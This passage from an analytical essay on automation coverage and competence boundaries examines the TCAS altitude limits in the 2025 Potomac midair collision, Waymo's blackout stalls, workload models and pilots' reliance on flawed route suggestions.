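Coverage of 80% can conceal very uneven treatment. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are typical and 200 are atypical, and that the system accepts 90% of the typical cases but only 40% of the atypical ones. It accepts 720 + 80 = 800 cases. If it makes 8 errors on the accepted cases, split evenly between the groups, its error rate is about 0.6% on the typical cases it accepts and 5% on the atypical ones.

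| | Typical cases | Atypical cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Coverage | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Errors | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 0.6% | 5% | 1% |
| Competent coverage | 89.5% | 38% | 79.2% |

When the system accepts a case, it is nine times as likely to be wrong about an atypical one as about a typical one, even though it has already returned most of the atypical cases. The gap between 89.5% and 38% measures its lack of universality, which can't be seen from either overall figure.

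Averages also depend on the mix of cases. If atypical cases doubled to 400 in every 1,000, coverage would fall to 70% and the error rate would rise to about 1.6%, even though the system had not changed. Coverage and error rates measured on last year's cases can therefore be wrong for this year's.

Reporting the groups separately helps, but small groups give imprecise results. Four errors in 80 cases, for example, are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 12%. Someone also has to define the groups before counting, so the method cannot measure performance on kinds of cases that nobody has thought of, which is where brittleness appears.

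### Why confidence thresholds fail on unfamiliar cases

A confidence threshold returns unfamiliar cases only if the system gives them low scores, and it may not. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise worn bearings from a vibration reading $x$, using machines with readings between 4 and 16. The program learns the rule

$$\text{confidence that the bearing is worn} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-10)/2}}.$$

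At a reading of 10 the confidence is 50%, and at 16 it is about 95%. A reading of 40 is far outside the training data and may well come from a broken sensor, but the formula gives it a confidence above 99.9999%, so the program would accept the case at any threshold in the earlier table. The confidence score measures how far a reading lies from the dividing line between "worn" and "sound", and readings unlike any in the training data can be very far from that line.

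Testing the score on ordinary cases, with readings from 4 to 16, would not expose the problem, because the program's accuracy on those cases could match its confidence exactly.

A separate check for unfamiliar data can help. The program could return any reading below 4 or above 16, whatever its confidence. If there are several measurements, though, each may be within its normal range while the combination is new. For example, the training data might include machines running hot and machines running slowly, but none doing both. The check also cannot use anything the system does not measure.

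### Collision avoidance near the ground

Engineers can fix a limit in advance instead of relying on a confidence score. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners has such a limit. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether one is likely to come too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, in which a voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the display highlights the other aircraft. If the threat increases, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "Climb, climb". Pilots must follow the command promptly, even if it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

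TCAS withholds these commands near the ground, below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Traffic advisories continue, but they are not spoken below 400 feet in a descent or 600 feet in a climb.

The altitude limits are meant to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers chose them, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could trigger commands in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits.

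A system that covers more situations is not necessarily more useful if its nuisance alerts lead people to ignore it. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of the activations of air traffic controllers' conflict alert are nuisances, which may make controllers slower to respond to the serious ones.

### What the crew of flight 5342 was told

On the night of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. At the controller's request, the jet's crew had agreed to switch to another runway, whose approach path passed over a helicopter route. A helicopter following the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on that approach.

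About 19 seconds before the collision, the jet's TCAS sounded the alert "Traffic. Traffic." The jet was turning towards the runway at about 450 feet, and the helicopter was roughly one nautical mile away. The alert did not include the helicopter's position, so the pilots would have had to look for it on the display. The flight recorder does not show whether the display gave the helicopter's direction. No command followed because the jet was already below 900 feet.

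The airline's manual told pilots to look for the traffic after such an advisory, but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the advisory. The jet's nose-up control input came just over a second before impact.

The jet's crew could also hear the controller ask the helicopter's crew whether they had "the CRJ" (the jet's type) in sight, and then approve visual separation, which made the helicopter's crew responsible for keeping clear. The jet's crew could not hear the replies, which were on another frequency. The NTSB thought the controller's words could have reassured the jet's crew, but it could not establish whether the crew had registered them.

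The pilots had little time to look for the traffic. The captain was controlling the turn, speed and descent, while the first officer was checking the approach and probably watching another aircraft take off. The NTSB had two other PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator, with a traffic advisory at about the same point. On a workload scale from 1 to 10, one crew's pilots rated the approach 5 and 4, while both pilots in the other crew rated it 7, a score classed as intolerable. The second crew abandoned the landing after the captain looked for the traffic and then found that their own aircraft was too high. Both crews knew they were taking part in an investigation, and the simulation did not include the gusts of the actual flight.

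Even a prompt search might have failed. The NTSB found that the helicopter was probably indistinguishable from the city lights for the first nine seconds after the advisory. That left about ten seconds, but FAA guidance estimates that pilots need about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and manoeuvre clear of it.

### What the altitude limit contributed

The airline's manual listed the altitude limits, and on this type of jet a display shows "TA ONLY" when TCAS is withholding commands. But when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, only one correctly gave the altitude that applied in this accident (Bramble, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

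This matters because a pilot who doesn't know the limit could be wrongly reassured when TCAS gives no command. Above 900 feet in descent, the absence of a command suggests that the conflict has not become urgent, but below 900 feet TCAS gives no commands, however urgent the conflict. Nobody can tell whether the crew of flight 5342 was reassured in this way, and five interviews are too few to show how common the gap in knowledge is.

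The NTSB asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory to estimate how much difference the limit had made. The laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each design, varying the errors in the tracking data. It counted a near collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and began to obey commands after five seconds.

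| Change to the equipment | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, a newer system for airliners, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, fitted to the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

A lower limit could have helped because the jet was still at about 313 feet a little over a second before impact. ACAS Xa with its present limits would have given a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but it would not have issued a command either. The improvement in the second row therefore depends on both the lower limit and the newer system.

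These estimates cover a single encounter, which was chosen because it ended in a collision. They do not show how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, where a sudden climb has its own risks. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa first, and to require them only if the evaluation finds them safe. No airline could have fitted ACAS Xa before the accident because manufacturers had not yet put it into service.

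The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and altitude limits. The altitude limit removed a last chance to avoid the collision, but the NTSB listed the limitations of the alerting equipment on both aircraft as a contributing factor, not as part of the probable cause. The probable cause was mainly the FAA's placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to act on the known risk, and the air traffic system's excessive reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The probable cause also included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error.

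The NTSB recommends lower limits, which would increase coverage by letting the system command a manoeuvre in more situations, and more transparent advisories that announce where the traffic is. In its simulation, a system that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft would have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." That would have told them where to look and given them 40 more seconds. The simulation does not estimate how often a crew would then have found the helicopter among the lights, so the better message has a less certain benefit than the lower limit.

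### Operational design domains

Engineers describe the limits of a system that drives a car or interprets camera images in an operational design domain, which covers conditions such as types of road, weather and traffic, because a single value such as an altitude cannot describe them. The operational design domain is not the same as the competence boundary, since a system may fail in conditions that the document includes or cope with some that it excludes.

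EASA, the European aviation regulator, wants developers of aviation AI to define in detail the conditions in which their systems are designed to operate. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA separates the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the "operational domain", from those for the machine-learning component, which need finer detail. It calls the component's conditions the "operational design domain", a term carmakers would use for the whole system.

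According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), developers describe a component's domain by listing the relevant variables, with the range and distribution of each. They then check whether the training data cover those conditions in realistic proportions, estimate how well the model will handle new data, and define what the component should do with data outside the domain. For the vibration program, they would list the range 4 to 16 and specify what the program should do with a reading of 40.

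The paper applies its method to a collision-avoidance system in the same family as ACAS Xa, whose precalculated tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the tables but loses some information, so it could give a wrong answer even in conditions within the domain. Researchers have therefore proposed combining the network with a safeguard that keeps the stored advice correct. The paper also notes that EASA sets objectives for defining these domains without prescribing how to meet them. Two developers could therefore describe the same system's limits in quite different detail.

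By late 2026 the framework was still a proposal. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a three-month consultation and a second notice, planned for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) listed the first notice and a proposed third issue of its AI guidance, dated 3 June 2026, among its recent work. It did not list the second notice and described the guidance as supporting future rulemaking.

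### Why an operator may not recognise the boundary

EASA recognises that a written limit is not enough to protect the operator. In its conference paper, it suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny. But a system that engineers can inspect thoroughly on the ground may still give a pilot in flight no sign that it has left its domain.

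The document may use variables the operator cannot see. A pilot can read an altitude, but not how noisy a sensor is or whether a combination of light and rain was rare in the training data. Conditions can also change during a task, when the operator is too busy to compare them with a list. The TCAS limit should have been much easier to recognise than most, because it depends only on height and on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. If four out of five pilots could not state even that limit correctly, operators are unlikely to remember a domain with dozens of variables.

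The system itself could monitor the limits and warn the operator when it crosses one. This should work well for conditions it measures reliably, such as altitude or speed. It works less well when the condition is hard to recognise, as Waymo's freeway problems suggest. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. The restriction covers all freeways, not just those with roadworks. A car can use its map to tell whether it is on a freeway, but a rule that excluded only work zones would require it to recognise them, which the cars had apparently failed to do.

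## How partial coverage changes the amount and kind of work

A system that decides 80% of cases does not usually remove 80% of the work. Staff may still check what it decides, and the cases it leaves tend to take the longest. A simple model combines these effects:

$$W = N[\,c\,m + (1-c)(t + r)\,]$$

Here $W$ is the total staff time, $N$ is the number of cases and $c$ is the system's coverage. Staff spend $m$ minutes on average checking each automated case. A residual case takes $t$ minutes to decide, plus $r$ minutes to reconstruct what the system has already done. For example, a caseworker may need to find out which records a program used, and a plant operator which valves the automation has moved.

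Suppose staff handle 100 cases: 80 easy ones that take 4 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 14 minutes each. Without automation, the work takes 320 + 280 = 600 minutes. A system that decides all the easy cases would handle 80% of the cases but save at most 320 minutes, or about 53% of the time, even if nobody checked its decisions. The table adds the time spent on checking and reconstruction. All the figures are illustrative.

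| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Reconstruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 320 minutes | 280 minutes | None | 600 minutes |
| Quick checks ($m$ = 0.5, $r$ = 3) | 40 minutes | 280 minutes | 60 minutes | 380 minutes |
| Slow checks ($m$ = 3, $r$ = 5) | 240 minutes | 280 minutes | 100 minutes | 620 minutes |

Automation cuts staff working time by 37% when checks are quick. If checks are slow, staff work longer than they did without the system, even though its coverage is the same.

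If a person needs $e$ minutes to decide an easy case, automating the easy cases saves time only when

$$m + r\,\frac{1-c}{c} < e.$$

The left-hand side is the staff time each automated case takes, including its share of the reconstruction. At 80% coverage it equals $m + r/4$, which is 1.25 minutes with quick checks and 4.25 minutes with slow ones. The slow-check figure is more than the 4 minutes a person would have needed.

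Transparency affects both $m$ and $r$, because a clear record of the system's reasons can shorten checks and handovers. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

The model measures work only in minutes, so it leaves out errors and mental demand. A manager could save another 40 minutes by cutting the quick checks, but then nobody would catch the system's mistakes. A day of only hard cases may also be more tiring than a longer day that includes easy ones.

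### The leftover principle

In the example, the average case that a person decides takes 6 minutes before automation and 14 afterwards, or 17 with reconstruction. *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, a Communications of the ACM column on computer system administration, calls this division of work the "leftover principle", in which engineers automate the easy parts and people do whatever is left over. According to the column, this work becomes harder because the mix shifts towards complex tasks and because people get less of the frequent, easy practice that kept their skills fresh.

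Only the second reason makes an individual case harder. The 20 hard cases in the example are the same as before, but staff now do nothing else. A hard case will take longer than 14 minutes only if staff lose knowledge they used to gain from the easy ones. Bainbridge thought this kind of loss was likely, and warned that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts more difficult.

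The column also describes a case in which the opposite happened. A team that ran a large cloud service automated the repair of its physical machines, and alerts to the person on call fell from one or two a day to usually less than one a week. With fewer tasks to think about, the team understood some of the remaining ones better. It realised that one very technical recovery procedure risked losing customers' data just to avoid a restart, and replaced it with a procedure it had already automated.

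This is one team's account of its own project, and the automation's design made the staff's work easier. It used the same tools and methods as the staff, showed what it was doing, and opened a request for help when it could not proceed, so staff had little to reconstruct when a case came back to them. They could also change the system, which pilots and caseworkers usually cannot do.

### Residual cases that arrive together

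The model gives the total amount of work but not when it arrives. Suppose each of the 20 hard cases takes 17 minutes, including reconstruction, for a total of 340 minutes. If they arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, one comes every 24 minutes and one person can finish each before the next arrives. If a storm causes all 20 to arrive in the first hour, the last one waits almost four and a half hours before that person starts on it.

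The cases an automated system leaves to people often arrive together because they share a cause. A storm might damage hundreds of properties in the same unusual way, and one gap in an insurer's system then affects all the claims at once. Staffing based on an average day will be far too low, and a backlog can build up.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 affected its driverless cars. Traffic signals began to go dark at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for staff to confirm that a car could cross an intersection began to far exceed their usual number. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these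 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in traffic, which waiting cars may have partly caused, and others had stopped for other reasons. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve Waymo's cars in at least 63 instances, and that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. It puts the number of stalled cars at over 1,500, but this seems to be the number of stops.

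Waymo's staffing relies on requests being spread out. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests and do not continuously watch the cars. If each request took one minute, 70 agents could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. But if 800 cars in a blackout each sent a request every ten minutes, they alone would generate 4,800 an hour.

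The real request rate is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey, who said none disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate these systems' coverage or how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

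Waymo had used the same confirmation checks successfully in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. One decision about the region can then replace many about individual junctions. This should help with power cuts, but another problem that affects many cars at once could still cause a surge in requests until someone identifies it.

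### Clumsy automation

Even in routine operation, automation can shift work from quiet periods to busy ones. Wiener called this "clumsy automation". Woods, Dekker and colleagues give the flight management computer as an example. During cruise, it follows the planned route and leaves the pilots with little to do. Near an airport, a controller may change the runway or the route, and the pilots then have to reprogram the computer while flying the approach and talking on the radio.

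A fall in average workload can hide a rise during the busiest phase. Suppose a flight has five hours of cruise, which takes up 40% of the pilots' capacity, and half an hour of approach, which takes up 80%. A new system lowers the cruise figure to 20% but raises the approach figure to 95%. Average workload falls from about 44% to 27%, so the system appears to be a success, but the pilots now have almost no spare capacity during the approach.

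Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain why the extra work comes at bad times. Their "escalation principle" is that people need to monitor, communicate and find out more as a situation becomes more unusual, urgent or fast-moving. They also have more reason to consult or redirect the automation, so the work of operating it increases at the same time. An awkward menu barely slows a pilot during cruise but may take up seconds the pilot needs in an emergency.

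Some evidence supports this account. *The Human Factors of FMS Usage in the Terminal Area* reports an experiment in which airline crews flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator near an airport. They spent more time looking down inside the cockpit and reported higher workload when they used the flight management system than when they used conventional navigation. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, now warns that automation can reduce workload in phases of flight that were already quiet but add to it when time is critical.

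The problem affects some pilots more than others. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) cites a NASA field study in which automation failed to reduce workload for about half the Boeing 757 pilots. This suggests that many of the other pilots did benefit, but overall ratings cannot show whether they had less to do during the approach or only during cruise.

Clumsy automation also occurs outside aviation. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* reports observations of a new computer system in heart surgery operating rooms. Staff adapted both the system and their own tasks to keep the work going. Such adaptations can hide a poor design from its makers, because the operation still succeeds.

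### Dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm

Partial coverage can also be better than full coverage. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (*The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and to decide whether a patient needs to see a specialist. The researchers judged each decision against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

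Doctors working alone were wrong about roughly 5.5% of the photographs, and an algorithm that decided every case was wrong about roughly 4%. When the researchers divided the cases between the doctors and the algorithm, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

To divide the cases, the researchers trained two further programs. One predicted how likely a doctor was to misjudge a given photograph, and the other predicted how likely the algorithm was to do so. Each photograph $x$ then received a triage score:

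$$\tau(x) = \text{predicted doctor error} - \text{predicted algorithm error}.$$

The photographs with the highest scores went to the algorithm and the rest went to doctors. The researchers tried giving the algorithm different shares of the cases and got the best results when it handled some but not all of them.

The gain has two sources. First, although the algorithm was better on average, on about 5% of the photographs doctors were less likely to be wrong. Second, the algorithm freed doctors to spend more effort on the remaining cases. If it graded half the photographs, for example, two doctors could grade each of the others without doctors doing more grading in total.

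The 3.5% result is evidence of better accuracy but not of less work, because the combined arrangement used as many doctors' grades as having doctors assess every photograph. A hospital that kept the algorithm's share but had only one doctor grade each remaining photograph would save labour but lose some of the improvement. Achieving the lower error rate takes much more of doctors' time than full automation would.

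Raghu and colleagues also looked for cases that the algorithm could safely decide alone. Using only the algorithm's uncertainty, they found a group containing 35% of the photographs on which it made no errors. Using the predicted errors of both doctors and the algorithm, they found such a group containing 44%. A hospital might therefore automate many cases even if it regards an algorithm's error as much worse than a doctor's. But an algorithm that made no errors in a sample could still make them on future patients, especially if a new clinic uses different cameras.

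The researchers also ranked the photographs by the errors that doctors and the algorithm had actually made, which nobody could know in advance. This ranking reduced errors much further. They concluded that better predictions of who will be wrong might improve results more than making the algorithm's diagnoses slightly more accurate.

The experiment, which used grades doctors had already given independently, shows that a good division of cases exists. It did not test how doctors perform after a month of seeing only the cases that are difficult for an algorithm, and it did not measure fatigue, loss of practice or the time needed to reconstruct the algorithm's reasoning. A hospital would still need to find out whether the benefit lasts once the division changes the doctors' work.

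### Does more automation make failures worse?

The workload model treats $t$ and $r$ as fixed, but both may rise as a system does more. Researchers have studied a closely related question using the degree of automation, which describes how much of each task a system performs rather than how many cases it decides (its coverage). The degree is higher if the system does more of the work at a given stage, or if it takes over later stages such as choosing and carrying out an action. Increasing either coverage or the degree of automation can leave an operator with less to do until something goes wrong.

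The best-known prediction is that a higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the system works, but make performance worse when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which they and others tested this prediction using 18 experiments.

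The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved (+0.51), but performance after a failure got worse (−0.34) and situation awareness declined (−0.29). Rated workload tended to fall, but less consistently (−0.24). It fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments that measured it, had no relationship with automation in four and rose in two.

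The harm seemed greatest when a system selected actions as well as analysing information. In experiments that compared designs with and without action selection, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This figure appears to come from only two experiments, so it is less reliable than it looks.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) therefore looked for the same effects among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

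Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computerised procedure system kept working and could help the crew respond. More support might well improve performance in that situation. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference.

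They also questioned the measure of situation awareness because it tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values, such as whether a valve was open. And the operators' own ratings of how removed they felt from the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

These objections are strong about failure, since an experiment in which the automation keeps working cannot show what happens when it stops. They are weaker about workload, because the lumberjack effect predicts that working automation should reduce it, and these crews showed no measurable reduction. The meta-analysis had also found mixed results on workload. A higher degree of automation therefore may not make an operator's job easier, even when nothing fails.

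Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments had used real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open in those settings. The experiments with students give reason to expect worse performance after a failure, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a control room.

### Partly automated driving

Partly automated cars provide more evidence about working automation. They steer and control their speed in some conditions, but the driver must supervise them and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and the rest in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

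Researchers found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. But drivers using automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone.

One explanation is that supervising the car takes about as much effort as driving it, which corresponds to a high value of $m$ in the workload model. Vasta and Biondi cite a 2023 study in which automation increased workload, and its researchers attributed the increase to supervising the system for a long time. Another explanation is that automation frees some capacity, but drivers use it for other activities. This is more worrying for safety, because drivers may be busy with a phone when they need to intervene.

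The averages do not show which explanation is right. The studies measured workload with questionnaires, physiological signals and reaction tests, and these measures often give different results. An average that shows no significant difference could also combine studies in which workload rose with others in which it fell. The meta-analysis excluded studies that looked only at drivers taking back control, so it does not show how well inattentive drivers respond when they have to take over.

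### Losing skills

Under partial coverage, people may lose some skills and keep others. In the example of 100 cases, experienced staff still decide the 20 hard ones, so they keep practising those. They lose practice at easy cases, which matters if the system breaks down and they have to decide all 100. New staff have no easy cases to learn from before they start on the hard ones.

There is little direct evidence on how long skills last. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reviewed 35 studies of adaptive automation, which passes tasks back and forth between person and machine as conditions change. Operators generally reported lower workload than with fixed automation or manual control. But none of the studies measured whether skills lasted over the long term. Only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline. Short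 experiments don't suit this question well, since a pilot or plant operator may go years without using a skill.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In the workload model, if office staff similarly decided 10 of the 80 easy cases themselves, they would spend 40 minutes on them and save 5 minutes of quick checks. Total work would rise from 380 minutes to 415, which is still 31% less than without automation. New staff would also have some easy cases to learn from.

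Operators can train on a simulator when practice on the real process is too dangerous or disruptive. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

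Employers may be reluctant to pay for training. Woods and Sarter found that airlines were under pressure to shorten training and tended to use improvements in teaching to save time instead of raising pilots' skill. People seemed to expect automation to reduce the need for training, although pilots now had to learn to manage the automation as well as to fly.

### When coverage is almost complete

If partial coverage causes these problems, a designer might try to automate nearly everything. The usual objection is that rare failures are harder to catch, because operators stop expecting them and have little practice in dealing with them. Whether this outweighs the benefit of fewer failures depends on the numbers. If a system decides $N$ cases, gets a share $p$ of them wrong, and the operator misses a share $q$ of those errors, then

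$$\text{uncaught errors} = N\,p\,q.$$

Suppose a system gets 1% of 10,000 cases wrong and operators miss 5% of its errors, or 5 out of 100. Engineers then reduce the error rate to 0.1%, but operators become less watchful and miss 60% of the errors. They now miss 6 out of 10, one more than before the improvement. If the error rate were only 0.01% and operators still missed 60% of the errors, they would miss an average of 0.6, far fewer than the original 5.

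The objection is therefore strongest when a system that people had been checking well improves moderately. It is weak where operators were already missing most errors, because their performance has little room to get worse. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a rare failure may do much more damage than a common one. An operator who notices a rare failure may still lack the skill to fix it.

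Bainbridge's advice for such failures depends on how much time they allow. If a process can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong, the operator can take over. If a failure develops faster, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised very often on a realistic simulator. If it develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, they should not build the process where the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience from everyday work.

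## Errors when a system advises outside its competence

A rare failure is hardest for an operator to notice when the system keeps running normally but gives bad advice about a case outside its competence. Designers usually rely on the operator to reject such advice. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested whether airline pilots would do so, and whether the design of the tool affected their decisions.

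### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Airline crews often change their route in flight to avoid storms, congestion or a closed airport. Layton and colleagues recruited 30 pilots from eight airlines and randomly gave each one of three planning tools. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. All three tools showed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel and time a route would need.

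With the sketching tool, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The request tool also let pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic tool had both functions and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

Each pilot replanned four flights. In the third, the aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms lay scattered across its path. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic tool suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was better. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, so the two could have grown together, and the eastern route also ran very close to the forecast position of an intense storm.

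The software made this mistake because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Its seemingly cautious default limits allowed no turbulence or rain and produced the more dangerous eastern route. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the software found a safer western route.

| Tool | Chose the eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
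| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Most pilots with the automatic tool did not accept its suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten explored alternatives in detail, so at least three of the four who chose the eastern route must have done so.

Layton and colleagues, who had asked the pilots to think aloud, offer a different explanation. Several pilots noted the suggested route and then worked out a western one. They rejected the western route only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They had no other alternative in mind, so they returned to the suggestion. They did not weigh the turbulence against the chance that the eastern storms would move or grow. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

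Psychologists call this shortcut elimination by aspects: rejecting an option on a single criterion instead of comparing options as a whole. The suggestion mattered because it was the route left after the pilot eliminated the alternative. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route used the same shortcut without any suggestion. He picked each leg by checking which next point was farther from nearby storms, and never compared the two directions overall. He also preferred the western route afterwards.

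### How the tool changed what pilots noticed

The first case helps explain why the pilots did not examine the suggested route more critically. A line of storms blocked a flight heading east from Portland, and all 30 pilots decided to pass to the north. Of the 20 pilots who had a search function, 18 took the computer's route, which turned back towards the destination close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant (p < .004).

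Pilots who sketched a route had to decide where to go after each navigation point. At one of these points, most zoomed in on the map, saw how close one option came to the storms, and so considered that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who looked at a finished route on a national map had no comparable reason to look closely. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but the same inattention to uncertainty could be dangerous where the computer's route was poor.

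Layton and colleagues therefore regard "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation to guide design. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that the term favours remedies such as training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes. For example, a pilot who has learned to distrust the computer might explore more alternatives but still reject the best one because of some turbulence.

The choices in the third case are weak evidence by themselves because the groups were small. Even if the tools made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the sketching and automatic groups would occur about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues write that a design could "induce 40% of the pilots" to choose a poor plan, but this overstates the design's effect, since one pilot in ten chose the same route without a suggestion. The pilots' comments while planning and the clear difference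 in the first case are better evidence that the tools changed how they thought.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported results for the 30 pilots and for 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a recommendation shown early can influence how people assess the situation and which solution they prefer.

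The computer's suggestions also prevented errors. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with a search function, 19 went north. In the third case, one sketching pilot went east, all the way around the storm, and used 24% more fuel than the western route. Sketching could also be laborious. Two pilots in the third case made six attempts at a route. Removing the suggestions would therefore replace some errors with others and give pilots more work.

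### When the machine controls the investigation

Layton's pilots could study the weather and draw their own routes regardless of the computer's suggestions. Operators have less chance of catching bad advice when the machine also controls what they investigate. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge, to find faults in equipment. Technicians entered the information the program requested, and it then produced a diagnosis.

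This arrangement coped badly with complications. The program could go off track if the designers had not foreseen the fault, if an instruction did not suit the conditions, or if the technician made a mistake in following it. Someone then had to recognise the problem and recover, which required the technician to understand the fault. But answering the program's questions did not involve the technician in diagnosis, so any thinking they did about the fault took place separately, alongside the dialogue.

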